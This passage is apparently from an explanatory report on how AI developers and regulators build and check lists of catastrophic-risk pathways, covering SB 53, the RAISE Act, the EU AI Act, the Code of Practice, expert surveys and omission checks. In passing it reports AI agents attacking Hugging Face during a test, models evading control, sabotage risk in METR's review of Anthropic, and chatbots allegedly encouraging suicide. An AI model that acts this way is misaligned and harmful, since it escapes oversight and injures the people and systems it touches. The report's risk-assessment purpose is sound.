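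The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about later models, and it did not test how much AI helps people who already have the practical skills and lack only one piece of knowledge.

### Do long chains make catastrophe unlikely?

A skeptic can accept all this and still argue that most catastrophes on the usual lists require too many steps to be likely. If ten independent steps each have an even chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 1,024. Each step also gives someone an opportunity to notice and intervene. On this view, assessors who write long, vivid scenarios overestimate the risk because they consider how plausible each step sounds without multiplying the probabilities.

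An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) by skeptics of AI doom predictions asks for closer scrutiny of "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and of the mathematics behind seemingly precise estimates. It criticizes a RAND Corporation study that ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, yet treated extinction through powerful greenhouse gases, produced secretly on a huge scale, as plausible. The authors ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also make more warheads.

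If two scenarios contain the same step under the same conditions, an assessor should give it the same probability in both. Checking for this is useful and can raise or lower an estimate. Assessors should be just as careful about multiplying step probabilities, which makes long chains look unlikely.

That multiplication assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose that ten steps succeed 90% of the time in a careless organization and 10% of the time in a careful one, and that half of all organizations are careless. Averaged over all organizations, each step has an even chance, as before. But the chance that all ten succeed is now:

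½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

This is about 180 times the estimate for independent steps. Almost all of the risk comes from the careless organizations, where the same bad management weakens every protection.

In practice, the conditions that lead to severe harm often occur together. According to Breakthrough Journal, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face involved impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. Because all three were features of the same test, multiplying their separate frequencies would have understated the risk.

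The number of steps also depends on who describes the scenario. An assessor could treat "a reviewer approves the change" as one step with a probability of 80%, or divide it into opening the file, reading it, missing the problem and clicking a button. The probabilities of the four smaller steps should still multiply to 80%, because together they describe the same event. An assessor who gives each of them 80% would reduce the total to 41% merely by adding detail. A detailed scenario may also be unlikely only because it is specific, while the same outcome could happen in many other ways.

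Repeated attempts weaken the argument further. In the fraud example, the letter succeeds 5% of the time. If the criminal can send it to 14 employees and needs only one to believe it, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. This is slightly higher than the 50% chance from sending a single letter improved by a model. A model could therefore make the fraud about ten times as likely by making it practical to send more letters, even if it writes them no better than the criminal does.

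Retrying does not always help. If the letter fails because it names a manager who left the company last year, all 14 employees may spot the mistake. And if the first employee to receive it warns the others, the criminal effectively has only one attempt. An assessor therefore needs to know what happens after a failure, including who hears about it and how quickly, before leaving the pathway off the list because a single attempt is unlikely to succeed.

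## How large a harm must be to count

An assessor may leave a pathway off the list because each successful attempt would do too little damage, even if every attempt would succeed. Developers set their own severity thresholds when they select threats, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have now also decided which risks the makers of the most capable models must assess. Only some of the legislators' rules set a minimum number of casualties, and some exclude pathways for reasons other than the size of the harm.

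### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk" and summarize their assessments whenever they release a new model.

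The definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a test of size with a test of conduct. On size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". On conduct, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

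- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A partial contribution can pass the size test, because the model only has to contribute materially. The conduct test is stricter. In the earlier blackout example, an untrained person used a model to attack the power grid. If that person directed each step, the model was under human oversight, so the pathway would probably fall outside the definition no matter how many people died. If the person instead gave an AI agent the order and left it alone, the same blackout might count.

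The conduct test also excludes most honest mistakes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case imagined a cloud outage in which a coding agent made a harmful change and a colleague approved it. The agent neither attacked anything nor evaded control, so the outage would not count even if it cost $10 billion. In its findings, the legislature lists both malfunctions and malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk, but under the definition a malfunction counts only if it leads to one of the three kinds of conduct.

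The casualty figure was negotiated. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft puts it at more than 100 people, while a later Assembly analysis puts it at more than 50. The change brought a pathway likely to kill 70 people within the definition of catastrophic risk. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

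SB 53 sets a lower threshold for reporting harm than for assessing it in advance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the duty to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. A single death can qualify, but only if it has certain causes, such as a loss of control over the model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

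New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law.

The two laws still differ. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that evading control counts in New York only if the model does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is circular because it uses the term "catastrophic risk" in the definition of that term. New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they set and assess their thresholds (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), whereas California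 requires only a description of their approach. The extra detail may help outsiders notice a missing pathway, but it adds no pathways to the definition.

### One event with 60 deaths and 6,000 events with one

The words "single incident" have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model carries out cyberattacks with no human oversight, so every attack meets the conduct test. In one scenario, a single attack disables a region's ambulance dispatch system and 60 people die. In the other, the model makes 6,000 separate attacks over a year, each disabling one patient's medical device and killing that patient.

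| | One large event | Many small events |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 1 | 6,000 |
| Deaths in each event | 60 | 1 |
| Total deaths | 60 | 6,000 |
| More than 50 casualties in a single incident? | Yes | No |

The scenario with 100 times as many deaths does not count. The gap widens when probability is included. If the large attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and the small ones are almost certain, the expected number of deaths that year is 0.6 in the first scenario and about 6,000 in the second.

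The same rule applies to financial losses. One theft of $1.2 billion passes the test, but two million thefts of $1,000 each, totaling $2 billion, do not.

One reasonable argument for treating sudden disasters separately is that when people die one at a time, somebody may notice the pattern and stop it before the total reaches 6,000. If the developer intervened after 1% of the deaths, the toll would be 60, the same as in the large attack. But somebody has to connect the cases first, which is harder when each death looks like an ordinary equipment fault.

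SB 53's definitions also leave open what counts as a single incident. If all 6,000 attacks followed from one faulty software release, a lawyer could argue that the release was the incident and that the deaths should be counted together. This would be harder to argue if hundreds of customers had set up the model in different ways. A developer who wants a short list of harm pathways can therefore treat the attacks as separate incidents, at least until a court rejects that reading.

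### The European Union's two approaches

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk from general-purpose models by three features and sets no casualty threshold. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists the features separately. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that companies build on one model. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

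It is hard to call 6,000 deaths a year insignificant, so the many small attacks would probably qualify. The link to advanced capabilities is the more restrictive condition. The outdated drug database in the prescription example would cause errors in a weak model as readily as in a strong one, so on a strict reading those errors are not a systemic risk, even if every pharmacy in Europe uses the same database.

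Article 9 takes a different approach for what the act calls high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must identify and analyze the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9 sets no minimum number of casualties, so a risk to one patient counts. If the prescription system were a high-risk medical device, its provider would have to consider the outdated database, the English-only allergy filter and the late kidney test.

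This duty does not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the start date for most high-risk systems, which had been August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, and the National Law Review lists fields that each date affects.

| Rule | Minimum harm | Other main condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | One of three kinds of conduct | January 1, 2026 |
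| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Modeled on California's | Similar list of conduct, with a narrower rule on evading control | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no figure | Specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread at scale | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | None | The system is in a high-risk category | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products |

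### How the Code of Practice builds a list

The Code of Practice gives much more detail than any of these laws on how to draw up a scenario set. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

Measure 2.1 describes a structured process with two routes onto the list. The first is an open search:

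1. Compile the risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyze the nature and sources of each one.
3. Decide which of them are systemic.

For the first step, signatories must consider information about their own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant the AI Office sends them. They also gather information that is not specific to a particular model, for example from published research, incident databases, expert interviews or surveys of people the model may affect.

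The second route is a fixed list of four specified risks, which every signatory must include whatever the search finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, from accidents as well as attacks.
- **Loss of control**, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, which includes making large, sophisticated attacks much easier for people to carry out.
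- **Harmful manipulation**, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The third entry would cover an untrained person who attacks the grid with a model's help. The Code therefore includes cases where a model contributes only partly to a cyberattack, while SB 53 probably excludes them.

Appendix 1 gives signatories examples to draw on in the open search, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, environmental harm, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. Many of these could never meet a test of 50 casualties in a single incident, because their victims suffer separately or lose something other than life or property.

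The appendix also doesn't require a harm to involve several failures. It lists "compounding or cascading", meaning that a risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, as a contributing characteristic, so a risk can qualify without it. The same is true of speed, difficulty of reversal and the ability of a few actors or events to cause disproportionate harm. The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that may give rise to one "alone or in combination with other factors". Its examples include unreliable performance, discriminatory bias, a tendency to make up information, and poor coordination with other AI systems. A failure in a single component can therefore start a systemic risk.

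A signatory could still exclude such a failure at the third step by arguing that the resulting harm is not specific to advanced capabilities, since less capable models also make up information, often more of it. A regulator might answer that people trust capable models with more important work, and that a mistake spreads further when thousands of products depend on one model. The AI Office wants signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm, but each signatory makes the initial decision itself.

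Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. The measure requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail but sets no minimum. Signatories later base their risk models on these scenarios. If a company's only scenario for cyber offence is an attack on a bank, its probability estimate may have little to do with attacks on hospitals, even though the heading covers both. Kaplan and Garrick's "pipe break" category posed the same problem for reactors.

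### What experts think the definitions leave out

An MIT-led study offers some evidence on whether the excluded risks are minor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel of professors, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk specialists from banks and other large companies.

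The experts considered 24 risks, though each person rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. If organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These were the five with the highest average severity:

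| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive pressure among developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only the first and third of the five overlap with California's list of conduct. The entry on false information covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, so it doesn't require an attacker or a model that acts against instructions.

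With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures in place, the experts expected less harm from every risk. Five risks still stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the concentration of power. SB 53's definition includes none of these three.

The word "catastrophic" needs care because its meaning varies so much. The table includes OpenAI's April 2025 threshold for severe harm for comparison, and its last column divides each financial figure by the corresponding number of casualties.

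| Threshold | Casualties | Financial loss | Loss per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

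The study's threshold for catastrophic deaths is one million, 20,000 times California's, so an event that kills 60 people is only "substantial" on its scale, two levels below catastrophic. But its financial threshold is low by comparison. An expert might rate a risk as catastrophic because of financial losses while expecting few deaths, so "a 10% chance of catastrophe" does not mean a 10% chance that a million people die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

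The study also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An annual total like this may consist of many small losses. The experts could therefore add up harms that California's definition counts separately, which may partly explain why so many risks reach the highest level.

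The percentages themselves deserve little weight. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They also warn against combining the percentages as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. That calculation would turn eighteen risks of 10% each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

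Comparisons between risks are more useful, though not entirely reliable, because a different group of 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. A separate question avoids this problem because everyone chose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and concentration of power came second, with 23.5%. Concentration of power therefore ranks high on both measures. The case for the importance of false information is weaker, because it is not among the five most common concerns.

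### Orphan risks

Legislators can also put a risk back on a developer's list of risks. Andrew Maynard, who researches risk and emerging technology, gives an example in a July 2026 paper for Future of Being Human. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. An "orphan risk" matters to society but is not addressed by a company's safety framework.

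OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, after 16 months, because it did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. In May 2026, in response to California's law and the EU's requirements, OpenAI published a separate document that covers harmful manipulation. This risk includes influence operations and election interference, so it overlaps heavily with the old category. OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory.

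Maynard sees little sign that the risk had suddenly grown in between, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. The timing and stated purpose of the document support this conclusion. The influence probably came from Europe, because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks but is not among the kinds of conduct in SB 53. Evidently, a company can add a risk to its list because a rule names it, even if the company's own severity threshold had previously excluded it.

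Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks companies keep: whether they can measure a risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit the work on it, and how much addressing it would disadvantage them against competitors. These explanations are plausible, but the return of manipulation is only a weak test of them. Persuasion is both hard to measure and unlikely to kill thousands of people directly, so it is unclear from this episode which filter removed it.

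Maynard discloses that he spent two days developing a draft with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, then three days rewriting it without the model's help. Anthropic is one of the companies he compares, so readers may want to check the comparison against the companies' own documents, which are public and dated.

### The case for a threshold

The best argument for a threshold is legal certainty. When Hochul signed the original RAISE bill, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". A company that faces penalties needs to know what it must do, and "more than 50 people" is much clearer than "significant impact".

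A numerical threshold is easier to apply after an event, when people can count the casualties, than before it, when nobody can predict whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55. The developer must also decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", for which SB 53 sets no number. Two companies with the same evidence could still reach different conclusions.

Legislators also want developers to concentrate on the worst dangers without burdening small firms. SB 53 already spares small firms through its limits on computing power and revenue, so protecting them does not require a severity threshold as well. Large companies can avoid most of the work by striking trivial pathways after listing them, as analysts do in an FMEA. A team that spent ten minutes on each of 400 pathways would need about 67 hours. It would notice in that time that one of the small harms might happen 6,000 times,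 and it could then reserve full assessments for the ten most serious pathways.

Companies may still prefer to apply a threshold before they list harms. If a listed harm occurred, plaintiffs could use the list to show that the company had foreseen it, so lawyers may advise keeping the list short.

### Do other laws cover the smaller harms?

Defenders of a high threshold can reply that a law on catastrophes does not have to cover every harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Laws on discrimination and data protection already deal with some of these, and Article 9 will apply to many more harms once it takes effect.

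*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that seven families sued developers of advanced AI in November 2025, alleging that the developers' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. These are allegations, but harm from conversations with chatbots is plausible enough for an assessor to consider.

SB 53 would almost certainly not require anyone to assess the risk that supportive conversations with an AI reinforce users' delusions. These conversations harm people one at a time, and they are not among the three kinds of conduct the law lists. The duty to report a death would not apply either, unless the death resulted from something like a loss of control.

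The Code of Practice includes public mental health among its examples of risks, so a signatory has to consider it in the open search. The signatory may then conclude that the harm is not specific to advanced capabilities, since people can also become attached to a simpler chatbot. If a user dies and the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the death, it must report this within 10 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. Such a report would help future users, but only once someone has linked a death to the model.

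A general-purpose chatbot does not fall into a high-risk category just because people confide in it, so Article 9 would not ordinarily apply. From August 2028, a company that sold the same model as a medical device for therapy might have to assess the pathway.

The families can still sue for damages, which gives developers a reason to look for such harms. But a lawsuit begins after the harm, and the families must show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is difficult when the person was already ill.

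California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, supports the reply more strongly. Since January 2026, it has required operators of chatbots that meet its definition of a companion to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, even if only one user is at risk. SB 53 does not impose this duty. However, the duty concerns suicide and self-harm, so an operator could follow the protocol without examining how weeks of agreeable conversation might deepen a user's psychosis.

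## Checking a scenario set before anything has happened

No law requires the operator to look for a pathway like this one, so somebody has to notice that it is missing. The people who wrote the scenario set can reread it for omissions, but experiments from the 1970s suggest that people are bad at finding them.

### How people judge a list with gaps in it

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw a fault tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw the same tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the named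 branches probably did not cover everything.

People who noticed that branches were missing should have counted those failures under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and about 8 to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 to other problems, but they attributed only 14.

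*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives detailed figures for the experiment and for a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The last column below is the actual increase in "other" divided by the increase needed to account for the missing branches.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the shortened tree | Figure consistent with the full tree | Share of missing failures moved to "other" |
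|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. This seems a little harsh, since with the same tree the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures and the students 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully.

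The estimates depended heavily on the drawing people saw, but the experiment does not show which estimates were right, because even the full-tree answers were guesses. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An AI developer with a short scenario set may therefore underestimate both the total risk and the share that comes from unlisted pathways.

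In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) consider three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may stretch a remaining branch to include them, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). A customer reading a developer's risk report could reasonably trust it this way, but that trust cannot excuse the developer's own omissions, because the developer drew the tree.

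Asking several experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent, this would happen only once in 128 such studies. But they were all judging the same embankment, so they could all have made the same mistake.

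### The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study discussed whether it had covered every potential accident in the reactor core and the spent fuel pool. Critics were not satisfied, and in July 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group published its findings in September 1978 as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

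According to Slovic and colleagues, the group was certain the study had understated its error bands, but added, "We cannot say by how much." The group blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk itself.

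The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. In a short history of the study, the commission calls the disavowal a public humiliation.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* finds that the two reviews generally agree, but defends the study's numbers. It estimates that if the study understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four, and that the study more likely overstated it. For example, if the study had predicted one accident in 20,000 years, the true rate would be no worse than about one in 5,000 years.

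Both sides could be partly right. A missing accident makes the calculated risk too low, and cautious assumptions about the listed accidents make it too high, so a list with serious gaps can still produce a reasonable total. But no one can tell from the total what to fix. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables that controlled them ran too close together. Overestimating how often each system failed might have compensated for leaving such a fire out of the calculation, but it would not have led anyone to separate the cables.

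Reviewers can find errors in a finished assessment by reading it, but to find omissions they need something to compare it with.

### Comparing the list with an outside taxonomy

The easiest check is to compare the scenario set with a taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting risks. An assessor goes through somebody else's categories and marks each as covered, missing, or irrelevant for a stated reason. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that a growing number of taxonomies are available, citing the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled at MIT, and taxonomies for narrower subjects such as chatbots, mental health and deepfakes. Yet they find that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

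Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use taxonomies because these can reveal additional risks and provide material for other methods. They distinguish between taxonomies derived from concepts and those derived from evidence, and the two kinds have different weaknesses.

A simple conceptual taxonomy might sort harms into four groups by whether a person or an AI system causes them and whether they are intentional. A developer whose list contains only terrorists with weapons and models with dangerous goals would see that it includes no unintentional harms. The four groups cover every pathway, but they are too broad to suggest any particular one. A taxonomy based on published cases is more specific, but it can include only what somebody has already described.

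The most likely mistake is to accept a matching heading as proof of coverage. Suppose a taxonomy has the heading "incorrect medical advice", and the operators of the prescription system have listed one pathway under it, in which the model writes a wrong dose and the pharmacist misses it. They mark the heading as covered, and the list passes the check. But that pathway accounts for only 200 of the 1,700 patients harmed each year. The list omits the outdated database, which harms 1,000, and late kidney tests, which harm 500.

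Checking a scenario set against several taxonomies helps less if their authors share ideas. AI risk research is a small field, and the same people often work together. Slattery and Henry Papadatos, for instance, are both coauthors of Ziosi, and Papadatos has also worked with Touzet on risk modeling. Three taxonomies from such overlapping groups do not amount to three independent searches for harm pathways.

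### Trying a second method

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques in any given situation. Some work forward from a possible future to its risks, and others work backward from a risk to its sources. Koessler and Schuett think fault trees and event trees (diagrams of what could follow from a starting event) may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because technical failures interact with economic, political and social factors.

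In the prescription example, failure mode analysis found pathways that harm 1,325 patients a year, and STPA added the late kidney tests, which harm another 500. Someone who used only failure mode analysis would have missed 27% of the 1,825 harmful errors.

Such a result does not prove that the second method is better, because some of the new pathways may come from looking twice. Suppose an analyst lists 12 pathways with failure mode analysis and then finds eight more with STPA. A fair test would have another analyst of similar skill use failure mode analysis both times. If that analyst finds six new pathways the second time, the change of method probably accounts for only about two of the eight. With one analyst in each condition, even that difference could be due to chance or a difference in skill.

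The cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better list, since the eight pathways are useful either way. It does matter if the second search finds nothing, because an assessor could take this as evidence that the list is complete when it may only reflect that both methods used the same diagram. If the diagram leaves out the laboratory, neither method will find the late test, however well the analyst applies it. The second analyst should therefore draw a new diagram, preferably after talking to people who work with the system.

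### Asking outsiders to look for pathways

A new analyst from another organization may also question assumptions that insiders take for granted. For instance, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case began with their own brainstorm and found harm pathways that required neither of the abilities DeepMind considered necessary.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's claims about its Claude Opus 4.6 model one by one. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic explained points privately, so reviewers with only the public version might have continued to press them.

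METR also identified a missing assumption. One of Anthropic's eight pathways involves sabotage inside other AI companies, and METR pointed out that the case against this pathway would be much weaker if another major developer used a Claude model at scale with less thorough safeguards. It wanted Anthropic to list the absence of such a developer as a claim its report depends on. A change at another company could then prompt a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

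A reviewer can also learn from mistakes that have little effect on the conclusion. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR then worried slightly less about that capability, but slightly more that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. Similarly, if outsiders quickly find a pathway that the developer missed, there are probably others that both have missed.

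Starting with the developer's list can weaken this check, because it puts reviewers in the same position as the students who saw a shortened tree. It would be safer to give reviewers a description of the system and have them write their own list before they see the developer's. This takes longer, and a developer in a hurry may prefer comments on a finished document. Outside reviewers also need to know enough about how people use the system, or they will produce a list that could apply to any model.

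### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

All these comparisons add entries to a list. A search for defeaters instead tests the argument that the list is good enough. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. Suppose the operators of the prescription system claim that their list covers every way a patient could receive a wrong dose. A reviewer might reply with any of these:

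- A new kidney test can arrive after the pharmacist approves a dose. This is a counterexample to the claim.
- The interviews with pharmacists took place before the operators replaced the allergy filter. The evidence is therefore out of date.
- Two analysts found nothing to add, but neither diagram included the laboratory. Their agreement does not support the claim.

The operators then record whether they have answered each defeater with evidence, accepted it as a remaining risk, or left it open. Someone other than the list's author should decide whether an answer is good enough, because the author has an interest in treating the defeater as resolved.

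Feakins and colleagues explain why such a search is needed. They call a safety case "paper safety" when it has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everybody already believes. They accept that researchers on AI safety cases do not intend this and that their tests can be rigorous. But they object that these cases tend to treat a system as safe because its developer can't find problems at release, whereas aircraft engineers build their case from decisions made throughout design and development. They also criticize a published example that supports the claim "no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence but no argument, which leaves a reviewer to guess which step to challenge.

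A reviewer who does not know where to start can use the errors that Slovic and colleagues found in earlier expert assessments. The questions in the last column are invented.

| What experts overlooked | Earlier example | Question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Poorly trained operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | What would a tired pharmacist do with this alert? |
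| Limits of current science | DDT was in wide use before scientists considered its side effects | What do months of conversation with a chatbot do to someone who is ill? |
| The system as a whole | DC-10 designers did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls | What else stops working when the drug database goes offline? |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Scientists were slow to discover how acid rain affects ecosystems | Which small errors add up over a year? |
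| Responses to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Will people check less carefully because there is a filter? |
| Common causes | One fire damaged five cooling systems at Browns Ferry | What do all the checks depend on? |

A list of defeaters can be incomplete for the same reasons as a list of pathways. A reviewer may raise 30 defeaters and see them all answered, while nobody thinks of the one that matters. A log with no open entries is therefore weak evidence unless the reviewers had the time, knowledge and independence to find serious objections.

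### Estimating what two teams both missed

When two teams list pathways separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many pathways both teams missed. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team lists 20 pathways and another lists 15, with 12 on both lists. Together they know of 20 + 15 − 12 = 23. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 pathways, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways that exist, its 15 entries imply a total of 25:

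N ≈ (20 × 15) ÷ 12 = 25

So about two pathways are missing from both lists. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance makes the total uncertain, with a rough 95% range from the 23 already known to about 28.

The estimate depends on which entries count as the same. If the teams describe two shared pathways so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls from 12 to 10 and the estimate rises to 30. If somebody merges two more pairs under vague headings, the overlap rises to 14 and the estimate falls to about 21. The person who matches the entries should therefore follow written rules and not know which answer the developer would prefer.

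A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the teams find pathways independently and that no pathway is harder to find than another. Suppose there are really 40 pathways. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any of the 20 obvious ones, but only a 10% chance of finding any of the 20 obscure ones. On average:

- each team lists 18 obvious pathways and 2 obscure ones, for a total of 20
- the lists have 16.4 pathways in common (20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1²)
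- the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4, or about 24.4
- the teams know of 23.6 pathways between them, so the estimate suggests that fewer than one is missing

In fact 16.4 are missing. The teams agree because they find the same things easy to see, so the formula wrongly implies that they have seen nearly everything. Shared assumptions have the same effect. If both teams assume that users are honest, they may agree on almost every accident and list no fraud.

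Teams with very different specialties can produce the opposite error. If one team looks mainly for attacks and the other mainly for accidents, their lists of 20 and 15 might share only three pathways. The estimate would then be 100, even if the true total is much smaller.

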